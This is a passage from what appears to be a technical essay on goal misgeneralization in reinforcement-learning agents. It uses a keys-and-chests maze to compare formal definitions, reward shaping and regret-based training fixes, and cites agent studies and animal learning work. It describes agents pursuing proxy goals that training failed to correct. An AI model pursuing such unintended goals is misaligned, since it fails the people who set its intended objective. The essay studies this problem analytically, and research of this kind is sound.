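| Open chests | It opens the chest late | Bad planning |
| Get keys | It takes every key by the shortest route | Competent pursuit of the wrong goal |
| Reach a particular square | It walks straight to each square it heads for | Competent, but these are the wrong squares |
| Move left or right | It makes every move without a slip | Competent, but these are the wrong moves |

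The verdict is poor skill only in the first row. In the other three, the agent is skilful but has the wrong target. The verdict changes after the first row because the mistake lies between the first two levels, where the agent has to turn "open chests" into a number of keys. If its goal is to open chests, it has chosen its means badly, but if its goal is to get keys, it is pursuing the wrong goal well.

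In the episodes where the agent chased the keys in its own inventory, by contrast, it opened no chests, gained no keys and never reached the square it was heading for, so it was incompetent at each of the first three levels. To call this behavior goal misgeneralization, we would have to invent a goal like "get as close as possible to a picture of a key".

The two kinds of failure can also overlap at a single level. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. In these agents, a goal failure means choosing an invalid target, and a capability failure means pursuing a target badly. But judging a target is also a skill, because the agent has to understand whether and how it could get there, so better estimates reduce both kinds of failure. Likewise, working out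 how many keys are worth fetching is a skill that also determines which keys the agent goes after.

### Can every bad plan be called a wrong goal?

The table suggests a general argument that every planning error is also a goal error one level down. Whenever an agent chooses its means badly, we can call those means its goal and say that it pursues this goal well.

Many failures that look like a wrong goal can also be explained as bad planning toward a higher-level goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees in a small grid where trees grow back faster when more of them are left standing. The agent learned continuously, with no separate test phase. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, got almost no reward for a long time, and only later learned to leave some standing. Shah and colleagues describe its goal at the peak of its chopping as somewhere between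 chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible, and count this as goal misgeneralization. But an agent whose goal was to get as much wood as possible in the long run would also have destroyed the forest if it planned only a few steps ahead.

The argument applies only if the agent does something reliably at the lower level, and an agent that moves at random doesn't. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compared two ways of explaining a path through a grid, as either the pursuit of one of four coloured balloons or a fixed set of reactions to whatever lies ahead. For a path of 100 random steps, the negative log-likelihood (lower means a better fit) was 144.1 for the pursuit of a balloon and 141.6 for fixed reactions. Both explanations fit worse than pure chance, which gives each of the four moves a probability of one quarter at every step and scores $100 \ln 4 \approx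 138.6$.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, make this stopping point exact. They measure how much better we can predict a policy by supposing that it pursues a given goal, with some degree of competence, than by supposing that it acts at random. In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. If it always goes to the cheese it scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If it goes there 80% of the time it scores 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, and would do so for any other goal too. (A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.)

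The redescription can be carried further, but the resulting goals are useless. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, where a planner is anything that turns a reward function into a policy. They show that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. They also construct a reward function that gives 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other, and pair it with a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward. Under that description, the key collector plans perfectly for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes.

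Koch and colleagues' rule against empty goals excludes this one, since we learn nothing from it that we couldn't read off the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations would not exclude such goals. Any pair of reward and planner is enough to reconstruct the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The empty pairs add almost nothing to the policy, so they are about as simple as a pair can be, while a sensible account of someone's values and biases will probably be more complex. Every sensible pair also has an about equally simple counterpart in which both the reward and the planner are reversed. For the key collector, this counterpart would describe an agent that wants the chests to stay shut but is consistently very bad at keeping them shut. Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal because simplicity depends on the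 programming language used for the description.

Orseau and colleagues give an example that seems to point the other way. A mechanical description of the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is very short. This works because we assume the network is good at Go. If an agent may plan badly, we also have to describe how it plans, and the description can lose its advantage in length.

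### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues build their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on Orseau and colleagues' comparison. Let $\tau$ be the path that a policy takes in the new conditions. An "agent" pursues some reward function $R$, and a "device" follows some fixed rule of reaction $d$. Each possible $R$ and $d$ gets a weight $\eta$ in advance, and the probability of the path under each heading is a weighted average:

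$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

These averages are the agent mixture and the device mixture. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new conditions is low and, on average over its paths, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is greater than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. We can then use Bayes' rule to infer which goal the agent seems to have, since the probability of $R$ given the path is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

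Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. They imitated goal misgeneralization with the shortest path to the goal's training location, although the goal was now elsewhere. They imitated a capability failure with a path that wandered at random for 50 steps, unless it crossed a route memorized in training, which it then followed to the end. With agents and devices equally likely beforehand, the probability that the path came from an agent was 0.9999 for the first kind and 0.0674 for the second.

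That separation is clear, but the case was easy. The possible goals were all grid squares, at a single level of the hierarchy, and the incompetent path was mostly random. The check included no agent like the key collector, whose competence at a lower level may or may not serve a higher-level goal. Paths that correctly reached the moved goal also scored 0.9999, so only the low reward shows that the first kind of path failed.

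According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Langosco and colleagues leave "low" undefined, and Shah and colleagues don't specify a point of comparison either. Other researchers have compared an agent with the best possible policy, with one that acts at random, or with having no agent. The choice matters if the key collector opens every chest but some of them late, because it then does worse than the best possible policy but far better than no agent.

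### Ten moves in the corridor

We can apply the same method to the ten-move detour in the corridor, where the agent makes four moves left to collect the two surplus keys and then six moves right to the chest.

To calculate $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$, Langosco and colleagues assume that the agent is nearly optimal. At each step it makes the best move for its goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise picks one of the four moves at random. The random pick is sometimes the best move, so the best move has probability $1-\tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon$ and each of the others has probability $\tfrac{1}{4}\varepsilon$. Because $\varepsilon$ is unknown, they average over every value from 0 to 1.

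If the agent values keys and chests equally and discounts at 0.9 per step, all ten moves are the best ones. The probability of the path is

$$\int_0^1 \left(1-\tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon\right)^{10} d\varepsilon \approx 0.12.$$

If it values keys alone, the first four moves are the best ones. After that there are no keys left to fetch, so every move is equally good and each has a probability of one quarter:

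$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{6}\int_0^1 \left(1-\tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon\right)^{4} d\varepsilon \approx 0.000065.$$

If it values chests alone, the first four moves are mistakes and the last six are correct:

$$\int_0^1 \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\varepsilon\right)^{4}\left(1-\tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon\right)^{6} d\varepsilon \approx 0.000007.$$

The path is about 17,000 times more probable if the agent values both than if it values only chests. If we thought the three goals equally likely beforehand, we should now be more than 99.9% sure that it values both.

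The calculation's result depends on assuming that the agent that values only chests can go left only by accident, four times in a row. But an agent could instead make the same mistake every time. Suppose we also allow a planner that wants only chests but follows the rule "take every key first", with the same random slips. All ten moves follow the rule, so the path again has a probability of 0.12. The path therefore can't help us choose between an agent that values keys and one that values chests and plans badly, and seeing it shouldn't change the odds we give the two.

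Armstrong and Mindermann stress that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, such as by being short-sighted, and that repeated mistakes produce wrong results in methods that treat errors as random noise. Random noise can account for some inefficiency. One of Orseau and colleagues' paths took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and it was still classified as an agent's. But a habit of fetching surplus keys is systematic, and a method that cannot represent bad habits will attribute it to a desire for keys.

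The options we allow also affect the first half of the verdict, whether the path comes from an agent at all. To show this, we need the probability that a device would produce the path. In Orseau and colleagues' version, a device reacts only to its last move and to whatever lies in the square ahead. If the corridor ends in a wall just past the last key, their formula, which averages over all such devices, gives the path a probability of about 0.000011. In the table below, we treat agents and devices as equally likely beforehand, and do the same for the options in each row.

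| Goals and planners allowed | Probability that the path comes from an agent | Best explanation of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Chests alone, nearly optimal planner | 0.39 | A device |
| Chests alone, keys alone or both equally, nearly optimal planner | 0.9997 | An agent that values keys and chests |
| Chests alone, either nearly optimal planner or "keys first" | 0.9998 | An agent that values chests and takes keys first |

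The 0.39 is close enough to a half that we shouldn't rely on it much, since it would shift if the devices could perceive a little more or less. The other two figures are far from a half and support opposite diagnoses. If the reward is low, both of those rows also meet the formal definition of goal misgeneralization, even though in the last row the agent has exactly the goal its designers intended. The definition doesn't require the agent's apparent goal to differ from the intended one. This rarely matters for agents that plan almost perfectly, because they rarely earn a low reward when they have the intended goal. It matters once we allow bad planners, which can have the intended goal and still earn a low reward.

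Orseau and colleagues found the same dependence in one of their examples, where a path headed for one balloon but turned towards another before reaching the first. When each agent had to keep a single goal throughout, the path looked more like a device's, with a negative log-likelihood of 64 for devices and 92 for agents. When agents could change goals, the figure for agents fell to 30, and the path was classified as an agent's. Langosco and colleagues left goal-switching out of their check. Including it would add another candidate for the key collector, an agent that first wants keys and then wants chests.

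### What Shah and colleagues count as a capability

Shah and colleagues avoid these mixtures and rely on their tuning test for capability. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model already does the corresponding task well without tuning. A consistent goal is therefore a capability that needs no tuning, and a model can have several at once. In goal misgeneralization, a model that is capable of the intended goal behaves consistently with some other goal instead.

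Under this definition, the key collector could get any of three verdicts. If we score it by the number of chests it opens, and it opens them all in time, its behaviour is consistent with both the intended goal and collecting keys, so nothing has misgeneralized. If the delay counts against it, the verdict depends on how quickly it could learn to leave surplus keys alone. If a few training mazes with plenty of keys would teach it to do so, it was already capable, and this is goal misgeneralization. If it would need to learn nearly from scratch how many keys are enough, it has a capability problem, even if its key-collecting looks purposeful.

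It is unclear how much tuning counts as quick. Shah and colleagues call this a thorny question even for their flight-booking assistant, and settle it by allowing themselves to reset its three weights directly. By this standard, the assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive flight but not the one with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no weight for daytime legs. A neural network trained on keys and chests has no labelled weights to reset in this way.

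We also can't tell from tuning which level was at fault. Suppose the agent stops collecting surplus keys after a short spell of extra training. It may have stopped valuing keys or given up the rule "keys first", and the behaviour would be the same in either case. We can use Shah and colleagues' definition to describe how easily the behaviour can be corrected, but not to determine whether the agent wanted the keys.

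The two definitions can therefore classify the same agent differently. An agent that values only chests but has a stubborn habit of taking keys first would be a case of goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, if we allow planners with such habits and the agent's reward is low. The same agent would have a capability problem according to Shah and colleagues if the habit took a lot of retraining to remove.

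*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) rules out bad planning by assuming that agents are robustly capable, meaning that they pursue their goal well in every setting. Suppose two goals have exactly the same best policies in all the training settings, but in some new setting every policy that is best for the second goal is very bad for the first. The paper's lemma says that training on the first goal can then produce a capable agent that pursues the second. The lemma fits CoinRun but not keys and chests. Even in the training mazes, an agent that wanted only keys would have no reason to walk to a chest, so the two goals don't have the same best policies.

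### Is the dispute only about words?

The same detour counts as a bad plan at one level of the goal hierarchy and a wrong goal at another. One might object that these verdicts differ only in vocabulary, since everyone agrees on what the agent did.

The objection is right about the first table in this section. Its four rows describe one agent making one mistake, and moving from the first row to the second wouldn't change what anyone expects the agent to do. But on the end reading, unlike the plan reading, the agent would give something up to have a key even when the key is no use for opening chests. The two readings can therefore lead to different predictions about mazes the agent hasn't seen, such as the corridor with surplus keys 20 squares away.

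Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits this reply. They show that even knowing what an agent would do in every possible state does not determine its reward function. More mazes would not help, because each maze tests a goal and a planner together. If the agent ignores the distant keys, someone who favours the plan reading can change the rule to "take every key within ten squares first" and still claim that the agent values only chests. A new maze can count against the plan reading only if supporters of that reading have said in advance what the plan is.

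Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a related assumption when they define distinguishing mazes, considering only policies that are *best* for the proxy goal. A real agent's low score in such a maze doesn't by itself show that it was pursuing the proxy, because it might have been pursuing the true goal badly.

The other reply to the objection is that the two readings call for different repairs. If the agent's goal is to collect keys, teaching it to plan further ahead might only make it collect them more efficiently, but if its goal is to open chests and it follows a crude rule, better planning could end the detours. However, a designer can add mazes with surplus keys to the training set without knowing which reading is right, because this penalizes the detours whatever causes them.

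After retraining, the designer would still need to know whether the agent puts some value on keys themselves or values only chests, because it will eventually meet conditions that the new mazes didn't cover. Suppose it has learned to leave keys alone once its inventory holds enough for the remaining chests, and someone then removes the inventory display. An agent that still puts some value on keys themselves has a reason to start collecting them again, whereas one that values only chests has no such reason, though it might still take too many because it can't tell how many it holds.

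## Why would training leave an agent collecting keys it does not need?

In the training mazes, taking every key is almost exactly what an agent whose only goal is to open chests should do. Collecting them all becomes a mistake when keys outnumber chests, which happens only after training.

### The changing value of a key

Suppose the agent holds $h$ keys and can still reach $c$ unopened chests. If it has enough time, it can open $\min(h,c)$ of them with the keys it has, so one more key lets it open

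$$\min(h+1,\,c)-\min(h,\,c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } h<c\\ 0 & \text{if } h\ge c\end{cases}$$

more chests. In Langosco and colleagues' training mazes, $h$ is below $c$ whenever there is still a key to fetch, so each further key is worth about one chest, or slightly less because the agent has to walk to it. The second case never comes up. A policy of taking every key and a policy of taking a key only if there is a chest left for it can behave identically throughout training, so the reward doesn't favour either.

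Keys also affect learning sooner than chests do, although they earn no reward. PPO favours actions that turn out better than the critic predicted, and for a single step, the size of this surprise is

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t),$$

where $V(S)$ is the critic's estimate of the return from state $S$. (In practice, PPO usually combines the surprises from many steps.) Suppose there is one chest within reach, and the critic's estimate is 0.5 while the agent has no key and nearly 1 once it has one. Picking up the key then gives a $\delta$ of about 0.5 without any reward, and PPO reinforces the moves that led to it. When the agent opens the chest, the reward of 1 only confirms the estimate, so $\delta$ is close to 0. Once the critic has learned what keys lead to, most of the signal arrives at the key. It arrives even in episodes that end before the agent reaches a chest.

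Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), compare such estimates to what psychologists call secondary rewards, which become rewarding because they predict a primary reward, such as food. In animals, a secondary reward stops being rewarding unless the primary reward keeps following it. An agent whose training has stopped can't unlearn its attraction to keys in this way, however many useless ones it picks up. But a critic's estimate should also rise after a key in an agent that wants only chests, so the rise is not evidence that an agent values keys for themselves.

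### Why a limited agent can do better with a proxy

The main question for Singh and colleagues is which reward an agent should learn from if its designer, or evolution, cares only about some other quantity, which they call fitness. They define the best reward function for an agent $A$ as

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big],$$

where $E$ is an environment drawn from a distribution $P$, $h$ is the agent's whole history in that environment when it learns from $r$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history. An agent that always found the best policy would do best with fitness itself as its reward. A limited agent may do much better with something else.

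In one of their experiments, an agent looks for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and when the agent eats it, another appears at the end of a different one. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The agent can't see a worm until it is on the same square, and it plans with a model that wrongly assumes its current observation contains everything relevant. When only eating earned reward, the agent usually got stuck and ate about one worm on average, while an agent that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward function they found gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the agent hadn't tried recently in the same state. With that reward, the agent ate about 409 worms.

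In another experiment, closer to keys and chests, the food was inside boxes, and the best reward function rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. With some other reward functions, the agent kept both boxes open even more of the time but often didn't stop to eat.

A network with no memory may have trouble computing how many keys it needs, in which case an attraction to keys could earn it more reward in training than a poor attempt to count them. The analogy isn't exact, because Singh and colleagues searched over reward functions, while Langosco and colleagues kept the reward fixed and trained the network. But it suggests that the end and plan readings may be connected, because bad planning could have led an agent to value keys. The best reward function also depends on $P$, the range of environments, so an attraction that makes up for poor planning where keys are scarce may reduce reward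 where they are plentiful.

### Which bonuses leave the best policy alone?

Designers sometimes add rewards for subgoals on purpose to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer can choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

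to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. This never changes which policies are best. The reason is that the bonuses cancel. Over an episode of $T$ steps, they add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, and this is the same whatever the agent does.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* show what can go wrong without a potential. A bicycle loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To encourage it, the designer adds 3 points for each step toward the goal. A step toward the goal now earns 2 points and a step away loses 1, so without discounting, the bicycle scores higher by riding in circles than by going to the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle circled its starting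 point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A potential would prevent this by subtracting 3 points for each step away from the goal.

A flat bonus for each key has the same fault as the bicycle's bonus, since the agent keeps the bonus whether or not it uses the key. To make the bonus safe, the designer could set $\Phi$ to $b$ times the number of keys the agent holds. The agent would gain about $b$ when it picked up a key and lose $b$ when it used the key or the episode ended, with a small penalty for each step it held the key if $\gamma$ is less than 1. A surplus key would then add nothing to the total.

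Ng and colleagues also proved that, if we know nothing more about the environment, the only safe changes to the rewards are adding potentials and multiplying all rewards by a positive number. If we do know more, other changes can be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies. A flat bonus for keys can be nearly harmless in the training mazes, where the agent needs every key and the bonus mostly affects the order in which it fetches keys and opens chests. So an agent that had learned to pursue chests plus a flat bonus for keys could do very well in training but take long detours when there are keys to spare.

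Klassen also describes a grid in which the agent has to pick up numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal, with a potential that rises as it collects them. That potential measures progress well because the agent always needs every flag. But the number of keys an agent needs depends on the maze, so a potential for keys would measure progress only if it stopped rising once the agent had a key for every remaining chest.

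### How weak is the correction?

Even a training maze with surplus keys may do little to discourage an agent from collecting them. In the corridor example, fetching the two surplus keys delays the only chest by eight moves. At a discount factor of 0.999, the detour costs

$$1-0.999^{8}\approx 0.008,$$

or 0.8% of the return. At 0.9, it would cost 57%.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also use a discount factor of 0.999, and their episodes last at most 128 steps, so opening a chest on the last step instead of the first reduces its value by only about 12%. Running out of time is much worse, because the agent gets nothing for a chest it hasn't opened. The reward does little to correct an agent that makes detours but still finishes in time.

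Their first theorem shows how a wrong goal can persist through training if it lowers the average return only slightly. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in maze $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and let $\tilde R$ be a proxy goal. A maze is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for $\tilde R$ is also best for $R$. It is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for $\tilde R$ falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return under $R$. A share $\alpha$ of the training mazes and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment mazes are $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. They scale returns to between 0 and 1 and assume that training finds a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

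Theorem 1 says that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that is best for the proxy in deployment and satisfies both

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}})\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Train}})-\varepsilon$$

and

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})\ <\ \max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})-\beta C,$$

where $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$ and $\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}$ are the two distributions of mazes. To prove it, take a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. In the non-distinguishing mazes, it loses nothing. In the others, it loses at most 1 each, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the mazes.

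The proof allows for the worst case, in which the policy earns nothing at all in a distinguishing maze. If it loses only $L$ there, the same argument works whenever $\alpha L\le\varepsilon$. For the corridor detour, $L$ is 0.008. With a tolerance of 1%, the detour could survive even if *every* training maze were like that corridor. (It would also cost little in deployment, unless the deployment mazes had much longer detours or tighter time limits.)

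The theorem shows that a bad policy can pass, but not whether training will find that policy or a better one. In another of their games, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese, which nearly always lies on a dish during training. Ordinary training was much more likely to produce a mouse that went for the dish when the network's input showed the dish in six layers and the cheese in one than when it showed each in a single layer. The proxy an agent learns may therefore depend on what stands out in its input.

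### Three keys and ten chests

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their version of keys and chests on a 13-by-13 grid in which each square had a 25% chance of being a wall. The usual training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind, and fewer if walls block the way. This avoids one problem with the original experiment, where a lower return at test might just have meant there were fewer chests to open.

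The keys-and-chests example fits their definitions only approximately. Their proxy goal rewards keys as well as chests, so an agent pursuing it in a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests will take some keys earlier than it should, and these mazes penalize it slightly. Some mazes with 10 keys hardly penalize it, for instance if all the keys lie on the shortest route to the chests.

In ordinary training, which the researchers call domain randomization, the mazes come from a fixed mixture. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing mazes, which in the keys-and-chests game are those with surplus keys, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0 and 100% for comparison. They trained each keys-and-chests agent for 400 million steps, then tested the agents in 256 distinguishing mazes. The agents misgeneralized unless about 10% or more of the training mazes had surplus keys. In the game with the dish,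 about 1% distinguishing mazes was enough to prevent this.

To check that the agents hadn't just become incompetent, the researchers also measured the average number of keys in the inventory during the test. They used this instead of the mixed reward because a precise proxy goal was hard to define for this game. As returns fell, this average rose. But it also depends on time. Because opening the last chest ends the episode, an agent that fetches ten keys and then delays opening the chests has a higher average than one that fetches ten keys and opens them at once.

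The size of the drop in return could also show whether agents left chests shut. On an open 13-by-13 grid, two random squares are fewer than nine moves apart on average, so visiting ten keys and three chests takes about 112 moves even in random order, and far fewer by a sensible route. Walls make the trip longer, but an agent that efficiently took all the keys first would still usually finish within 128 steps and lose only a few percent of its return. If the return fell by more than 12%, some agents must have left chests shut. But we can't tell from an average over many mazes whether they never turned to the chests, got stuck or took a poor route.

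### Choosing mazes by regret

Distinguishing mazes may be rare in the supply of training mazes, and a designer may not know what to look for. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried methods that select mazes by regret, which is how far the agent's return falls short of the best possible:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

The ideal policy minimizes regret on the worst distribution of mazes an adversary could choose. Their second theorem shows that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this ideal is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on *every* deployment distribution. When the agent can see the whole maze, some policy is optimal in every maze and so has zero regret. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on the worst distribution, and so on any deployment distribution. The designer doesn't need to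 know the proxy, but must be able to train the agent in distinguishing mazes and reward it correctly there.

They tested two practical versions. Prioritized level replay (PLR) estimates the agent's regret in new mazes, keeps those with the highest regret in a stock of 4,096, and trains on them. A more flexible method, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of the mazes it trains on. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls, keys and chests but not change the number of keys or chests. So ACCEL could make more mazes with surplus keys only by editing one of the rare mazes that already had them.

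With exact regret, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing mazes tested, down to one in 100,000. If an agent keeps collecting keys while chests stay shut, its regret in that maze is high, so ACCEL keeps the maze and trains the agent on it and on edited copies of it. In further experiments where ACCEL could also change the numbers of keys and chests, it could prevent the failure even when the original supply contained no distinguishing mazes.

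To get the exact regret in keys and chests, though, their program had to find the best return in each maze by checking 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and opening chests. This is the planning problem the agent is supposed to learn to solve, and in most real tasks nobody has such a solution.

The alternative was to estimate regret as the highest return an agent had ever achieved in a maze minus its current average. In keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Suppose an agent has never opened more than one of the three chests in a maze with surplus keys, and now always opens one. Ignoring the discount, its estimated regret is $1-1=0$, although its true regret is 2. In a maze with many chests, the same agent has once opened three and now averages 2.5, so its estimated regret is 0.5. The method keeps the second maze, although the agent has more to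 learn from the first. Chests are scarce in mazes with surplus keys, so an agent is unlikely to reveal the error by getting a high return there by luck. Copying and editing mazes seems to have made ACCEL's results worse, perhaps because it filled the stock with variants of the wrong mazes.

Choosing the mazes with the lowest returns doesn't work either. In the game where the cheese is usually in the corner, about 80% of the mazes chosen this way had unreachable cheese for most training mixtures. The agents failed even in ordinary mazes, both in that game and in keys and chests.

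### What the repair tells us about the cause

Surplus-key mazes penalize useless detours whatever causes them, so the success of this repair is poor evidence about why the agent makes them.

Even the second theorem's guarantee covers only the agent's returns, not its motives. At a discount factor of 0.999, an agent could make the corridor detour and still have a regret below 1%. A slight preference for keys could therefore persist in a policy that came within 1% of the optimal return.

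The experiments count against one version of the plan reading, in which this kind of network can't learn when to stop collecting keys. The same network did much better when enough of its training mazes had surplus keys. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained each agent from scratch, so their results don't show how quickly an existing key collector could change, which we would need to know to apply Shah and colleagues' test of capability. To find out, someone would have to retrain an existing key collector for a short time. They could start with the keys-and-chests game in *jaxgmg*, a public code library for studying goal misgeneralization.

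Agents trained only in mazes with surplus keys did poorly in mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the usual training mazes for the other agents. So an agent can also fail when keys are scarcer than they were in training. This suggests that each agent learned habits suited to one kind of maze, rather than a general way to work out how many keys to fetch. Those habits could be crude plans, reflexes or built-in assumptions about how scarce keys are, and they could include valuing keys too little or too much.

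## Do agents pursue a subgoal that has no use?

A simple test of whether an agent wants something only as a means is to make that thing useless and see whether the agent still pursues it. Psychologists have tested rats in much this way since the 1980s, and two experiments with artificial agents have the same structure. In one, shields protect an agent from monsters, and then the monsters disappear. In the other, a language model finds a key in a maze with no door. Both agents still pursued the useless object to some extent, but it is harder to say why.

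### A test from animal learning

Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press a lever for food. It may press because it wants food and expects the lever to provide it, or the sight of the lever may now trigger the press on its own. Psychologists call the first a goal-directed action and the second a habit. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* uses a definition from the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which a goal-directed action depends on both knowledge of what the action causes and the value of that outcome. An experimenter can test whether an action depends on either one by changing it.

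Outcome devaluation changes the value of an outcome. In the version described in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, an animal learns to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for a sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it have as much as it likes of one of the two. If its actions are goal-directed, it should now do less of the action that earns that food but keep doing the other. The second food is a control, because a full animal might do less of everything.

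The experimenter gives no reward during the test, so the animal can't learn from new presses that the lever no longer brings anything it wants. It has to work that out from two things it already knows, that the lever delivers a particular food and that the animal has had enough of that food. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes of free access either to the flavour of liquid food they had worked for or to a different flavour. After limited training, they pressed the lever less when they had filled up on the flavour it used to deliver.

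Contingency degradation instead changes the causal link between pressing the lever and getting food. The experimenter starts giving the animal the same food whether or not it presses, so a goal-directed animal presses less. *Corticostriatal Intrusions* traces this set of tests to Dickinson and Balleine's work in the 1990s.

Removing a subgoal's use in a game is most like contingency degradation. Once the door is gone, an agent can reach its goal without the key, just as the rat can get food without pressing the lever. Devaluing the chests would be harder, because the key collector has no appetite to satisfy and no longer learns from reward.

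The animal tests also assume that the animal wants only the food, and the same can't be assumed of an agent that collects keys. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes a test for rats that have learned to run a maze for food. Experimenters pair the food with an injection that makes the rat ill, and if the rat still runs the maze as before, they call the running a habit. This makes sense because the rat probably wanted only food from the maze. But an agent could have come to value keys or shields for themselves, so if it keeps collecting them once they are useless, the end, plan, belief and reflex readings all remain possible.

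Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if the devaluation in an animal experiment is too weak, goal-directed actions persist and look like habits. Similarly, an agent's interest in a useless key tells us little unless the agent can recognize that the key is useless.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues' monster gridworld amounts to a test of this kind. The grid is 14 squares by 14 and starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent can hold up to ten shields, and it sees the whole grid and its shield count. It earns 1 point for an apple and nothing for a shield. When a monster catches the agent, the agent loses one shield and the monster disappears. If the agent has no shield, it loses 1 point instead. Each monster has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, so it averages 1.2 squares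 per turn to the agent's one. The agent can dodge the monsters for a while, but it can't outrun them.

An extra shield is useless if the agent already holds one for every remaining monster, just as an extra key is useless without a chest to open. If destroyed monsters don't come back, the agent never needs more than five shields in an episode, and it needs none once the monsters are gone. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards.

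The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200. An agent hardly has time to find five shields and meet all five monsters in 25 steps. In the longer test episodes, trained agents often destroyed every monster, after which shields had no use.

For each episode length, Shah and colleagues trained ten agents from different random starting points for at least 3 billion steps each. They dropped the best and worst of each ten and ran the other eight for 100 test episodes each. They plot the averages over the course of an episode but give no totals for shields or apples.

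The 25-step agents collected more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents. The 100-step agents, which had seen grids without monsters in training, behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent that moved at random. An agent that walks from apple to apple covers more ground than a random one, so it should run into more shields by accident. Neither group collected more than the random agent, which suggests that shields had stopped attracting them.

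The 100-step agents also help to rule out the possibility that the 25-step agents failed simply because the episodes ran longer than in training. The 25-step agents' network probably had a memory, since Shah and colleagues describe it as their CoinRun network with a simpler image-processing part, and the CoinRun network had one. A memory that has never run for so long could make an agent behave oddly whether or not there are monsters. But the 100-step agents also went past the length they had trained on, and they still behaved like the 200-step agents. The 25-step agents therefore more likely failed because they had so little experience of grids without monsters.

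The 25-step agents clearly lost reward by collecting surplus shields, whereas the key collector may only have opened some chests late. Every episode in the monster gridworld has a fixed length, so each step towards a shield leaves one fewer step for reaching apples.

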